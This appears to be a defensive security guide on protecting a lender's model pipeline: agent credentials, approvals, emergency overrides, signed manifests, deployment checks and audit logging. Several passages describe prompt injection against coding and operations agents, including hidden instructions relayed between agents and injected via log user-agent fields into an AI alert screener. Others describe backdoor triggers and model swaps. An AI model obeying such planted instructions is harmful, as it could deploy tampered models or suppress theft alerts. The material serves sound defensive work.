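Pellam's engineers may also use AI agents, such as a coding agent that edits training code and an operations agent that monitors the servers and responds to faults. When an engineer starts an agent from their own computer, it often uses their credentials. It can then do anything the engineer can, and the logs record its actions under the engineer's name. Each agent should have its own identity, with fewer rights than the person who uses it.

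The coding agent needs to propose code changes, start training runs and read test scores. The operations agent needs to restart servers and restore an earlier approved version. Neither agent needs the other's rights or the right to approve a model. Pellam should also stop the coding agent from changing the release pipeline's scripts without a person's approval, because the pipeline runs them with its own right to deploy.

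Agents need tighter limits than staff partly because they may follow instructions hidden in the text they read. An attacker can put such instructions in a bug report, an error message or a loan application. If the agent that reads them can both register and deploy models, one successful attack could be enough to deploy a tampered version to customers. If the operations agent can deploy only approved versions, the same attack might cause an outage or an unwanted rollback, but it can't introduce a new model.

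Two agents are also a poor substitute for two people. If both run on the same language model, the same hidden instruction may work on both. The coding agent could also pass the instruction on by copying it into a version's description, where the operations agent would read it. Pellam can let an agent summarise test results for the reviewer, but the approval should come from a person using credentials that no agent can access.

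### What separation costs

AWS rates its single-account design as the cheapest to run, its central design as moderate and its hybrid design as the most expensive. Some of the extra work needs doing only once, such as sharing the registry and setting permissions on both sides of each boundary. AWS's *Centralize model governance with SageMaker Model Registry Resource Access Manager sharing* (2024) reports that customers had previously needed complex access policies and custom integrations to share models between accounts. Other drawbacks remain. For instance, a model's training history stays in the account that recorded it, so engineers can't see it in the deployment account.

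For a small team, the shortage of people may matter more than the cost. With three engineers, Pellam could use Nash and Poland's flexible rule, so that nobody approves their own version. A pull request is a simple way to apply it. Barking Iguana's *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker*, a practitioner's blog post, describes storing a pointer to the current model in the code repository, so that a colleague approves a new version by reviewing the change to the pointer. The team has to match the repository's history with the deployment records by hand.

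If Pellam had only one engineer, it couldn't separate duties. The engineer could still keep a second login for approvals on a different device. This would hinder a thief who had stolen the everyday login, but it wouldn't restrain the engineer.

The problem in larger teams is that reviewers may approve versions without reading the evidence. If Pellam's reviewer got 30 versions a week across all the company's models and had seven and a half hours to review them, each version would get 15 minutes. A reviewer who approves everything adds a name to the record but doesn't stop an attacker who controls the training job.

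MLflow suggests promoting low-risk models automatically if they pass set tests, and keeping a named approver for high-risk ones, such as those that affect credit decisions. If 24 of the 30 versions were low-risk and promoted automatically, the reviewer would have 75 minutes for each of the other six. Loan-reader would be one of those six, so it would get a more careful review.

Anyone who can edit the automatic tests or lower the pass mark can in effect approve a model, so the researcher shouldn't control either. In MLflow's scheme, the pipeline attaches the risk level when it registers a version, so a tampered training job could label loan-reader "low risk" and avoid human review. Pellam should set each model's risk level in advance and store it where the training job can't change it.

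### Rollbacks and emergency overrides

Some changes can't wait for a reviewer. If version 13 starts recommending loans for applicants who plainly can't repay them, the engineer on call needs to remove it at once. The simplest response is to go back to version 12, which the reviewer has already approved. Pellam can give on-call staff the right to redeploy earlier approved versions and nothing else. MLflow recommends keeping the previous version's server software running, and estimates that this can shorten a two-hour incident to five minutes.

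A rollback right is less dangerous than a full deploy right, but an attacker could use it to bring back an old version with a known fault, so the reviewer must be able to withdraw approval from old versions. An attacker who can write to storage could also tamper with version 12's files and then cause a fault in version 13, so that Pellam's own staff would roll back to the tampered model. Rollbacks therefore need the same file checks as new releases.

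Sometimes no earlier version will do, perhaps because they all share the fault. Pellam then needs an emergency override, a logged procedure for bypassing normal approval. It might work like this:

1. The on-call engineer requests emergency access, stating the reason and the version to deploy.
2. A second person on call, from another team, confirms that the emergency is real.
3. The system grants the engineer the right to deploy that version for one hour.
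4. The system immediately alerts the reviewer and the engineer's manager.
5. By the next working day, someone who took no part in the decision reviews the version and either approves it or has it removed.

The second person only has to decide whether there is an emergency, which is much quicker than reviewing a model. A company too small to have two people on call could drop this step and rely on the alert and the later review, but then anyone who stole the engineer's login could use the override alone.

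Reviewing a model after deployment limits how long a bad version stays in use, but it can't undo what that version has already done. Suppose Pellam receives 400 loan applications a day. A tampered version that ran for one day before review would affect all 400. If unreviewed emergency versions could handle only 5% of applications, it would affect only 20. The other 380 would need a safe alternative, such as staff reading them without the model.

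An override also gives attackers a reason to cause an emergency, such as a server failure on a Saturday night, because they may then face a weaker check. Honest staff may misuse it too if normal approval takes three days and the override takes ten minutes. Pellam should count how often people use the override. If they use it every week, normal approval is probably too slow, and speeding it up would do more good than adding further conditions to the override.

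## Tying an approval to the exact model that is served

Pellam's reviewer approves version 13 by name, but the servers load whatever files are in the storage bucket. Replacing those files with a model an attacker has prepared is called a swap attack.

The attacker doesn't have to wait for a release. KServe, a widely used open-source platform for serving models, fetches the model from storage each time a new copy of the service starts (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*). The download happens after the cluster has finished checking the request, and nothing compares the files with a reference. If Pellam's cluster added a server on a busy afternoon, that server could load a file that an attacker had swapped that morning. The older servers would still be running the approved model, so customers would get answers from two different models under one version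 number.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider swap attacks more worrying than direct edits to a model's weights. Crude edits such as adding random noise make the model visibly worse, while an attacker can train a replacement separately and test it before using it. They argue that the most promising defence is to sign saved copies of the weights and verify them at each stage of development.

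### Digests, manifests and signatures

The reviewer can close the gap by approving a digest as well as a version number. SHA-256, a common way to compute digests, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. The cluster can therefore compute the digest of each file it downloads and load the file only if its digest matches the one the reviewer approved.

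Loan-reader consists of several files, so Pellam needs a manifest, which lists each file and its digest. The manifest for version 13 might look like this, with the digests shortened.

| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| weights-1 | 8c41…e07b |
| weights-2 | 19fd…42a6 |
| weights-3 | d3b7…905c |
| configuration | 60ae…1f38 |
| tokenizer | f215…c9d4 |
| prompt template | 47c8…ab10 |

Pellam would use the manifest as follows:

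1. The training job computes the six digests, writes the manifest and signs it. The signature is a value computed from the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it.
2. The reviewer downloads the files, checks them against the manifest and tests those copies.
3. If the model passes, the reviewer signs a short approval containing the model's name, the version number and the digest of the manifest.
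4. When a server starts, it verifies both signatures, computes the digests of the files it has downloaded and compares them with the manifest.

If an attacker replaces weights-2, the new file's digest won't match 19fd…42a6, and the server won't load it. If the attacker also edits the manifest, the training job's signature on it will no longer verify. An attacker who had stolen the training job's key could sign the new manifest, but the manifest's digest would differ from the one in the reviewer's approval, so the swap would also require the reviewer's key.

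The manifest has to cover every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, which leaves templates and metadata open to change. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack described in the paper. In a related example from Banerjee and Aarne, an attacker leaves the weights alone and adds a backdoor's trigger phrase to the system prompt. The server should also reject files the manifest doesn't list, because some loading software runs any code it finds beside the weights.

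### The available standards

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard format for such signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) says that an OMS signature contains a digest for each file and one signature over the whole list. The OMS signature sits in a separate file, so a company can sign a model without repackaging it. The company can use its own keys or certificates, or a service called Sigstore.

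Sigstore removes the need to keep a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training job proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, which people can add to but not alter. A company can also run a private copy of the service, which would suit Pellam if it didn't want outsiders to see when it signs models.

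The signed statement inside an OMS file uses a format from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps that produce software. An in-toto statement lists files by their digests and contains a claim about them. The developer ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that several kinds of claim can use this format, including model signatures, lists of a model's components and SLSA provenance records.

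SLSA, now at version 1.2, is a framework for grading how well a production process resists tampering. It uses provenance records, which are signed accounts of how, where and from what inputs an artifact was made. For version 13, the record could list the base model, the dataset snapshot and the commit of the training code. An OMS signature shows that the training job signed the files, while a provenance record would also let Pellam reject a version trained with code that no colleague had reviewed. The researcher's code must not have access to the key used to sign this record, or it could sign a false one.

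These tools are usable but still young. Google (2025) announced version 1.0 of the signing library in April 2025, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, is still labeled "alpha". The library's developers handle SLSA records for models in a separate project, which works with GitHub's and Google's cloud services. PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software, listed Red Hat's build of the signing tool as a "Tech Preview" in April 2026.

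### Who signs and who verifies

Some large publishers now sign their models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) reports that the company signs all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face. Google has also tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its model hub.

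Verification is less common. NVIDIA's packaged model servers automatically check downloaded files against checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* leaves customers to verify the signature themselves by running a series of commands manually. One command downloads NVIDIA's public certificate from the same service that supplies the models, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Pellam would do better to get the certificate once by another route and keep its own copy.

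Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined code from 817 public repositories that used Hugging Face models with known security problems. None of the recurring patterns they found included checking where the model came from. Developers who use models with published warnings may be less careful than most, so the result doesn't show how companies generally behave. Evidence from companies is scarce. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of controls on production models. They describe rules that automatically block a model without verifiable provenance, but found that relatively few of the studies had tested their proposals in realistic production settings.

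### The deployment check

The deployment check is the automatic test that a server runs before it loads a model. Pellam's check would need four inputs:

- the release request, which gives the model's name, the version and the digest of its manifest
- the downloaded files, with the signed manifest and the provenance record
- the reviewer's signed approval
- a policy that lists the identities allowed to sign, the oldest version allowed and any approvals the reviewer has withdrawn

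It would then run these steps:

1. Verify the reviewer's signature on the approval.
2. Confirm that the approval matches the name, version and manifest digest in the request.
3. Confirm that the version is recent enough and that the reviewer hasn't withdrawn the approval.
4. Compute the digest of the downloaded manifest and compare it with the one in the approval.
5. Verify the training job's signature on the manifest, and check the provenance record against the policy.
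6. Compute the digest of every downloaded file and compare the results with the manifest, rejecting any missing or extra file.
7. If every test passes, load the model. If any test fails or can't finish, keep the server out of service and alert the reviewer and the log account.

With this check in place, the registry's "approved" status is only a convenience for staff. Someone without the reviewer's key can't get a version served by changing it.

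Kliukovkin has proposed a similar check for KServe, and the project's community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. The check would stop a server from starting if the signature is missing, the signing service is unreachable or the checking program crashes. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature. The same attacker could still use the check to prevent new servers from starting, but Kliukovkin considers this the right trade-off. The proposal also includes a warning-only mode for companies that are still signing their older models, but this mode gives no protection.

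Red Hat ships a tool that adds signature verification to any service with a particular label. The tool can't require one exact digest, and anyone who can deploy a service without the label can avoid the verification.

The best place for the check depends on how Pellam stores its models. If Pellam packages loan-reader as a container image, the release request can name the image's digest. The cluster can then verify the image's signature before starting the server, and the container software fetches exactly the image with that digest. If the model is a set of loose files in a storage bucket, the check has to run during the download, because no earlier step reads the files.

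Someone could still change the files after the check. In KServe, other programs in the same service may be able to reach the folder that holds the downloaded model, and the download step doesn't run again if only the main program restarts. Pellam should give the model server read-only access to the folder and keep unnecessary programs out of the service. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend periodically comparing the models in use with their reference digests, ideally through a hardware-protected channel.

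### Who should hold the signing key

Anyone who holds the approval key can approve models, regardless of the registry's permissions. The reviewer should hold it, preferably on a hardware device that signs without releasing the key. Sigstore's signing tool supports such devices. The training job needs a different key because its signature only shows what the job produced.

The registry administrator shouldn't be able to sign approvals. An administrator can't get an unapproved version past the deployment check even by editing every entry in the registry, but with the reviewer's key, they could approve any version that the training job had signed, including versions the reviewer had rejected.

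The release pipeline is an even worse place for the key because it can already deploy. If it also runs the researcher's test script, the researcher could have the script sign an approval and then release a model alone.

Google's experiment with Kaggle shows how convenience can undermine this separation. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and limits who can sign for an organisation. Publishers have nothing new to learn, so more of them may sign. However, Kaggle also vouches for the uploader's identity, so an attacker who controlled Kaggle might be able to sign as any user. Pellam would take a similar risk if it let its registry sign approvals for the reviewer.

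The policy that lists trusted keys needs equal protection, because anyone who can add a key to the list can approve models with that key. Pellam should store the policy where the registry administrator and release pipeline can't edit it, and require two people to approve each change.

### Stolen keys and withdrawn approvals

Keeping the reviewer's key in a hardware device stops a thief from copying it, but an intruder on the reviewer's computer might still send the device a false approval to sign. Requiring the reviewer to press a button for each signature makes this harder. With Sigstore there is no long-lived key to steal, but an intruder who takes over the reviewer's login can request a new certificate. Sigstore advises signers to watch its log for signatures they didn't make, which can reveal the intruder only after they have signed something.

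An approval remains valid after its Sigstore certificate expires, because Sigstore deliberately keeps old signatures verifiable. If the reviewer later finds a fault in version 11, someone has to add its approval to the policy's list of withdrawals.

A stolen key is harder to deal with. Suppose a thief copies the reviewer's key on Tuesday and Pellam discovers the theft on Friday. Removing the key from the policy blocks any approvals the thief signed, but it also invalidates the genuine approvals of versions 12 and 13. New servers couldn't start, and the engineer on call couldn't roll back. The reviewer would need to confirm which manifests were genuine and quickly sign them again with a new key.

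A trustworthy record of signing times would make recovery easier, because Pellam could keep the approvals signed before Tuesday and reject the later ones. Pellam can't rely only on the date in the approval itself, since the thief could write any date there.

### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature stays valid after a better model replaces the one it covers. Suppose version 9 of loan-reader has a known fault that an applicant can exploit. An attacker who controls storage could put version 9's files, manifest and approval at the address for version 13. Every signature would be genuine, but the deployment check would still reject the files because the request specifies version 13 and its manifest digest.

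A weaker check that accepted anything the reviewer had signed would load version 9. Kliukovkin warns that it could also accept a different model, such as one Pellam uses to sort its post, if the same person had approved it. The approval therefore has to include the model's name and version.

Pellam can set the oldest allowed version to 12, so that staff can roll back one step but nobody can return to version 9. It also has to make sure that servers read a current list of withdrawn approvals, because an attacker might otherwise give them last week's copy, from before the reviewer withdrew an approval. Pellam could sign a new list every day and have servers reject any list more than 24 hours old. If the signing system failed, however, new servers could be unable to start, so Pellam might prefer a limit of two or three days. Kliukovkin's proposal leaves open how to keep such information current.

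### The time needed to hash a large model

Computing a digest, or hashing, means reading every byte of the model. Kliukovkin measured the overhead with test files about the size of 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter language models.

| Size | Download only | Hashing during download | Hashing after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

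Hashing the larger model during the download added no measurable delay, while hashing it afterwards added about 20 minutes because the computer had to read it all back from disk. These figures don't include the time to verify signatures, which doesn't depend on the model's size. The test machine had a fairly slow disk. With much faster storage, a single processor core might not hash the files as quickly as they arrived. Pellam could then hash several files at once, since each has its own digest.

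Other measurements suggest that hashing alone takes minutes for the largest models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a processor took up to 26 seconds to hash an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters and a size of about 8.6 GB. At that rate, 140 GB would take about seven minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports several minutes for a 100 GB model.

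Gan and Ghodsi hashed the model's weights on the GPU that runs the model. Their fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, depending on the model and the type of digest. It also hashes the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory, which leaves an attacker less opportunity to change them between the check and their use. The method splits the weights into blocks and combines the blocks' digests, so its result differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of a file. Pellam would have to use the same method for signing and verifying.

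### Models that change after approval

Many companies compress a model before serving it, for example by quantization, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. This produces new files with new digests, so a signature on the original weights doesn't cover them. The person who compresses the model can sign the new files, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest person can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored file.

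One solution is for someone else to repeat the compression and compare digests. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded all the settings this requires. In a trial on four repositories, they couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they added two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of some models, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. Exact checking is therefore often possible, but only if the publisher keeps better records.

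Because Pellam compresses its own model, it has the simpler option of doing so before the review, so that the reviewer tests and approves the files that the servers will load. This also helps protect against an attack that repeating the compression can't detect, in which someone prepares the original weights so that compressing them correctly produces a harmful model. The reviewer would be testing the compressed model, though the tests might still miss the harm.

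### Verification before and during training

Pellam should begin its chain of signatures by verifying the publisher's signature on the open-weight model before fine-tuning it. Otherwise, if an attacker had already swapped that model, Pellam would build loan-reader on the replacement and sign the result. Google recommends verifying a model when another training run uses it as a starting point, as well as when someone uploads it to a hub and when a team selects it for deployment.

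Verification is much harder during training. Banerjee and Aarne note that the weights change so often that there is no fixed digest to compare them with. Pellam can sign each checkpoint, a copy saved by the training job as it runs, and verify it before resuming from it. This would reveal a swap made while a checkpoint was in storage, but not a change made inside the running job. Fully recording every training step would make an investigation easier, but Banerjee and Aarne expect the storage demands to be a major obstacle.

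Signatures also can't show that a model was harmless when someone signed it. Google's assurance that users can trust a signed model assumes that nobody has compromised the training systems. If poisoned training data gave version 13 a backdoor, the training job would still sign the manifest. If the reviewer's tests missed the backdoor, version 13 would pass every step of the deployment check, and Pellam would serve the approved model with the backdoor in it. The signed records would help mainly after someone noticed the problem, when Pellam could use them to identify the dataset and code behind version 13 and to find other versions trained on the same data.

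## Logging registry access separately and comparing it with deployments

The deployment check runs when a server loads a model, so it can't detect someone copying version 13 out of storage. An intruder who controls a server can also turn the check off. Pellam therefore needs one log of what happens in the registry, another of what its servers are running, and a program that compares the two.

### The events to record

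Every log entry needs the time, the identity that made the request, the network address it came from and whether the system allowed it. Most registry events need more fields.

| Event | Further fields |
|---|---|
| Read or download | Version, files, number of bytes sent |
| Registration | Version, manifest digest, training run |
| Approval or withdrawal | Version, manifest digest, test results the reviewer relied on |
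| Alias move | Alias, old version, new version |
| Permission change | Identity affected, right added or removed |
| Deletion | Version, manifest digest, whether the files went too |

MLflow advises logging every change of a model's state, not only promotions to production. Refused requests are worth logging too. AWS publishes a sample log entry in which a user called "intern" attempts an operation without permission. One such entry means little, but 50 in a row from the training job's account would suggest that someone is testing what the account can do.

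Databricks' *Audit log reference* covers most of the table. It lists separate events for creating a version, setting or deleting an alias, changing a tag and changing permissions. It also has an event for each temporary credential that lets someone read a version's files, which shows who had access and when. The credential event has no field for the amount of data read, so an investigator can't tell whether someone opened the configuration file or copied all the weights. The alias event records only the new version, so the investigator has to find the old one in an earlier entry.

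The listed fields for these events don't include a digest either. A sample entry from AWS records someone creating a model from a container image labelled "latest". That label can point to a different image the next day, so it doesn't reliably identify the one used. Pellam's deployment check already computes the digests of the files it loads, so the simplest fix is to have it send the manifest digest to the log account after every successful start as well as every failure.

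The name in a log entry may not identify a person. Entries from SageMaker's Studio workspace show the role a user works under by default, according to AWS's *Logging and monitoring*. If five researchers share a role, their downloads all appear under one name. A company can add each user's profile name with the sourceIdentity setting. AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026) describes another option, which passes the individual user's identity through to the log.

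### Services that don't log downloads by default

Cloud providers usually log changes to a registry automatically. Several of them don't log reads of the files unless the customer asks.

| Service | Changes to the registry | Reads of model files |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | On by default | Off by default |
| Google Cloud | Always on | Off by default |
| Azure Machine Learning | Off until the customer turns them on | Off until the customer turns them on |
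| Databricks | In the audit log | Credentials for reading are in the audit log |
| Hugging Face | Partly, on paid plans | Not in the audit log |

On AWS, the logging service CloudTrail records every administrative call to SageMaker. However, AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* explains that CloudTrail doesn't record reads of individual files in a storage bucket unless the customer turns on that logging. If Pellam kept the default settings, an intruder with the researcher's credentials could copy version 13 directly from the pellam-models bucket without leaving a CloudTrail entry. AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends turning on this logging for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data. It costs extra, and a busy bucket can quickly produce thousands of entries, so Pellam could turn it on only for the buckets that hold models.

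Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* says that customers of Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, can't turn off the records of model uploads, exports, alias changes, deletions and deployments. An official export is therefore always logged. Copying the same files from their storage bucket is logged only if the customer has turned on read records, which Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says are off by default for everything except some services of BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

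An organisation can enable Google's read records for all its projects, and nobody can then turn them off for a single project. But a project's administrator can still add identities to an exemption list, and Google doesn't record reads by those identities. An intruder with that power could exempt the account they planned to use, so Pellam should raise an alert whenever the list changes.

Azure Machine Learning can record each read of a registry with the user's name, the model's version and the time, according to Microsoft's *AmlRegistryReadEventsLog*. As with Databricks, the record has no field for the digest or the amount of data read. Microsoft doesn't collect these records until the customer creates a diagnostic setting that specifies which records to collect and where to send them. The underlying storage needs its own setting, with separate categories for reads, writes and deletions.

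Turning on a logging setting doesn't guarantee that the records arrive. A customer reported on a Microsoft-hosted support page that storage reads and writes were being logged but deletions never were, although the setting for them was on. Pellam can test for this by reading, writing and deleting a harmless file, then checking that the log has an entry for each action.

Hugging Face's logs leave the most out. The complete list of event types in its *Audit Logs* includes changes to members and repository settings but not downloads or commits. Pellam would have to use the repository's own history as its record of commits. *Download Analytics* gives each member's total downloads in bytes but not which models they downloaded, so a member who took 14 GB might have copied loan-reader or a public dataset. *Publisher Analytics* offers a record of each request as an add-on to the Enterprise Plus plan,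 but replaces users' identities with irreversible hashes. Pellam could see that one user had downloaded from loan-reader's repository many times, but not who it was or which versions they took.

### A separate account for the log

An intruder who takes over the registry or the servers will want to delete the evidence. If the intruder could edit both logs, comparing them would prove nothing. Pellam therefore sends both logs to the log account. Neither the registry's administrators nor anyone who can deploy models controls that account.

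The registry and the serving cluster can each add entries to their own area of the log account, but can't read, change or delete anything there. Separate areas stop an intruder on the serving cluster from forging a registry approval. Wherever possible, the cloud platform should write the entries, because a training job that logs its own activity can leave things out.

AWS suggests storing file-access records in a separate account to make them easier to organise and search, though protecting them from tampering is a better reason. On Azure, customers can send logs to a different subscription or to a different tenant, which has its own directory of users. A separate tenant is safer because an administrator in one tenant doesn't automatically have power in the other.

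The log account also needs write-once storage, which prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a file before a set date. CloudTrail's built-in event history can't be altered, but it covers only 90 days. That is too short if an attacker tampers with a model in April and nobody notices until September. AWS lets customers continuously copy events to their own storage, and recommends covering every region. A copy that covered only the region Pellam normally uses would miss a server that an intruder started in another. Pellam could keep entries for as long as a model version is in use and for two years afterwards. Since nobody can delete them early, they shouldn't contain loan applications or other customer data.

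Databricks strongly discourages moving its audit logs off the platform, because they contain sensitive details that could help an attacker. The concern is reasonable, but if the only copy stays on the platform, Pellam must trust the administrators whose actions the log is supposed to record. Pellam would do better to export the entries about models and permissions, and let very few people read them.

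An administrator who can't edit the log may still be able to stop new entries from reaching it. The log account should therefore raise an alert if a source that normally sends many entries stops sending them.

### Detecting an altered entry

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable by linking each entry to all the earlier ones. If H is a digest function such as SHA-256, the log account computes a value for each event from the event itself and the value before it:

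h(i) = H(h(i − 1), event i)

The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0). CloudTrail's files don't list events in any particular order, so the log account has to number them as they arrive.

Suppose an intruder wants to hide a download by the researcher's account and rewrites the second entry below. The digests are invented and shortened.

| i | Original event | Original h(i) | h(i) after the change |
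|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training job registers version 14 | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Researcher downloads version 14 (rewritten as "views the entry for version 14") | 5c09 | e27b |
| 3 | Reviewer approves version 14 | 91de | 0f64 |
| 4 | Promotion account moves the alias | 7b20 | c8a5 |

If the intruder changes only the text, anyone who recomputes the chain will get e27b for the second entry, where the log still has 5c09. A more careful intruder would also replace the last three values, making the log consistent again. To detect this, someone outside the log account must have saved the original final value, 7b20, which would not match the new one, c8a5. If that person had also saved a3f1, they would know that the change came after the first entry.

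If an intruder deleted the fourth entry, the first three would still form a valid chain, but the same saved value would expose the deletion. Entries logged after the last saved value don't have this protection, so if Pellam saves the value every hour, an intruder who controls the log account can rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected. A chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged or an entry that was false from the start.

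### Public and witnessed logs

A witness is an independent party that regularly receives the latest value, checks that the new entries only add to the old ones, and signs the result. An intruder who controlled Pellam's log account would also need the witness's key to rewrite anything the witness had signed. Witnesses who compare values can also expose an operator who shows different versions of the log to different people, for example by giving auditors a clean one.

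A public log lets anyone act as a witness. Sigstore's log arranges its digests in a tree, so a program can confirm that one entry is among a million by checking about 20 digests. However, a public log would reveal how often Pellam releases models, and possibly their names. Pellam could reasonably start by sending an outside auditor one 64-character value a day, which gives much of the benefit and reveals almost nothing.

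### Comparing running models with approvals

The comparison program runs in the log account every hour and can read both logs but change neither. It works as follows:

1. List every server that answers users, taking the list from the cloud provider and not from the release pipeline.
2. Get the manifest digest of the model that each server has loaded.
3. Look for a signed approval of that digest. Report the server if there is no approval, if the reviewer has withdrawn it, or if the server started before the approval without an emergency override.
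4. For each running version, find out who registered it and who approved it, tracing software accounts to the people who control them. Report the version if one person did both.
5. Add up each identity's downloads over the past 24 hours. If they amount to a whole model, look for a server start, a test run or an approval that explains them, and report the identity if there is none.
6. Report any source that has gone quiet and any break in the hash chain.

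A short invented example shows what it can find. Pellam's registry log for one Tuesday contains nine entries.

| Time | Identity | Event | Version | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Training job | Registers | 14 | 71ce |
| 10:40 | Reviewer | Downloads 14 GB | 14 | 71ce |
| 13:15 | Reviewer | Approves | 14 | 71ce |
| 13:34 | Serving cluster | Downloads 14 GB | 14 | 71ce |
| 14:50 | Cloud administrator | Gives the reviewer the right to register | | |
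| 15:05 | Reviewer | Registers | 15 | b0d8 |
| 15:20 | Reviewer | Approves | 15 | b0d8 |
| 15:54 | Serving cluster | Downloads 14 GB | 15 | b0d8 |
| 21:48 | Researcher | Downloads 14 GB | 14 | 71ce |

The deployment log lists three servers.

| Server | Started | Version label | Digest of loaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13:34 | 14 | 71ce |
| B | 15:54 | 15 | b0d8 |
| C | 18:20 | 14 | 4e9a |

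Server A has an approved model. No approval contains the digest 4e9a, so server C is running a model that nobody approved. A comparison by version label would have missed this, since server C reports that it is running version 14. The registry log has no download at 18:20, which suggests that the files came from somewhere else. The deployment check should have kept the server out of service, so someone has probably disabled the check on that machine. Pellam should take server C offline before investigating. An intruder with full control of a server might make it report a false digest, so a separate program should measure the loaded files where possible.

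Version 15, on server B, has an approval, but the reviewer both registered and approved it. The explanation may be innocent, such as the job that registers new models failing and the administrator letting the reviewer register this one by hand. The training job had signed the files, so they passed the deployment check. But only the reviewer decided that this version should go live, so Pellam should have someone else review it and should remove the reviewer's right to register models.

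The researcher's download at 21:48 is the hardest to judge. The reviewer's download that morning led to an approval, and each of the cluster's downloads coincided with a server starting, but by Wednesday evening nothing had followed the researcher's download. The researcher may have been comparing versions, or someone may have stolen their credentials. Pellam has to ask the researcher, preferably by phone, since an intruder might be reading their messages. Pellam could wait two hours instead of 24 for an explanation to appear before asking, but it would then question many more people whose test runs hadn't started yet.

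### Too many alerts

Download alerts are hard to use because thefts are rare and downloads are common. If a hypothetical company has 20,000 downloads a day and a rule flags 0.5% of them as unusual, staff get 100 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, those would take nearly 17 hours to review, which is more than two full working days for one person. If there were one theft a year and the rule caught it, only one of the year's 36,500 alerts would be real. Staff would probably stop reading carefully long before they had gone through that many.

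The company can reduce the number of alerts by treating software and people differently. Suppose the serving cluster and other automated jobs make 19,000 of the downloads. These jobs are predictable enough for an exact rule, such as one copy of the model for each server that starts. If 40 servers start and the cluster downloads 41 copies, someone should look into the extra one. The other 1,000 downloads, made by people, would produce five alerts a day at the same 0.5% rate, or 50 minutes' work.

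Grouping related alerts also helps, because one person copying Loan-reader's six files can set off six alerts. The program should add up downloads over weeks as well as days, because a thief could take 1 GB a day for two weeks. A decoy model that nobody has any reason to open takes even less work, and almost any download of it deserves an immediate response.

In a company where people make most of the downloads, an AI model could screen each alert first by checking it against calendars, support tickets and recent test runs. If it closed 90 of the 100 alerts, the rest would take a person 100 minutes. The company would need to know how often the AI model closed alerts about real thefts, which staff could estimate by staging thefts. If it passed all 60 staged thefts on to a person, they could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than one in 20 similar thefts, though a real thief might behave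 differently.

Attackers can also use the log to pass instructions to the AI model. AWS's sample entries include the "user agent", a line of text that the caller's software supplies, and an intruder could use it to tell the model to close the alert. The model should therefore be unable to change the log or the rules, and a person should recheck a random sample of the alerts it closes.

An outside firm hired to monitor a company's systems may not monitor these records. Expel, a security monitoring company, doesn't watch Google's data-access logs for threats and uses them only to assess other alerts and to investigate. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, proposes log review as a control alongside logging in its draft guidance on securing AI systems.

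### How much a log can prevent

A log by itself does little to prevent theft. In Kliukovkin's tests, downloading 14 GB took just over three minutes, so a thief could finish copying loan-reader before anyone read the alert. Limiting how much each identity can download per hour would do more to stop the theft, and Pellam can use the log to help choose that limit.

Logging can deter employees, who know their names will appear beside whatever they take. It deters an outsider with stolen credentials less, because the log will show an employee's name. That employee may need the recorded network address to show that someone else used the account.

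A log is mainly useful for finding out what happened. After a theft, Pellam can use it to find out which versions the thief copied and which credentials to cancel. If someone tampered with a model, the deployment log shows which servers ran it and for how long, so Pellam can identify the loan applications that need a second look.

The cloud providers' logging documentation gives no measured times from an intrusion to its discovery, so Pellam must estimate this delay itself. If log entries take up to 15 minutes to arrive, the comparison runs hourly, and the engineer on call takes up to 30 minutes to respond, an unapproved model could run for up to an hour and three-quarters. At 400 applications a day, spread evenly, it would handle at most about 29 in that time. This estimate doesn't apply to an approved model with a backdoor, because the comparison would never flag it.

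### Periodic access reviews

Logs record what people did, so they don't show unused rights, and a dangerous right may go unused for months before someone misuses it. Every three months, Pellam should list each identity's rights and remove any it no longer needs. The list has to include inherited rights. Databricks has one request that returns only the permissions granted directly on a model and another that also returns inherited ones. A review based on the first would miss a manager who inherits the right to deploy.

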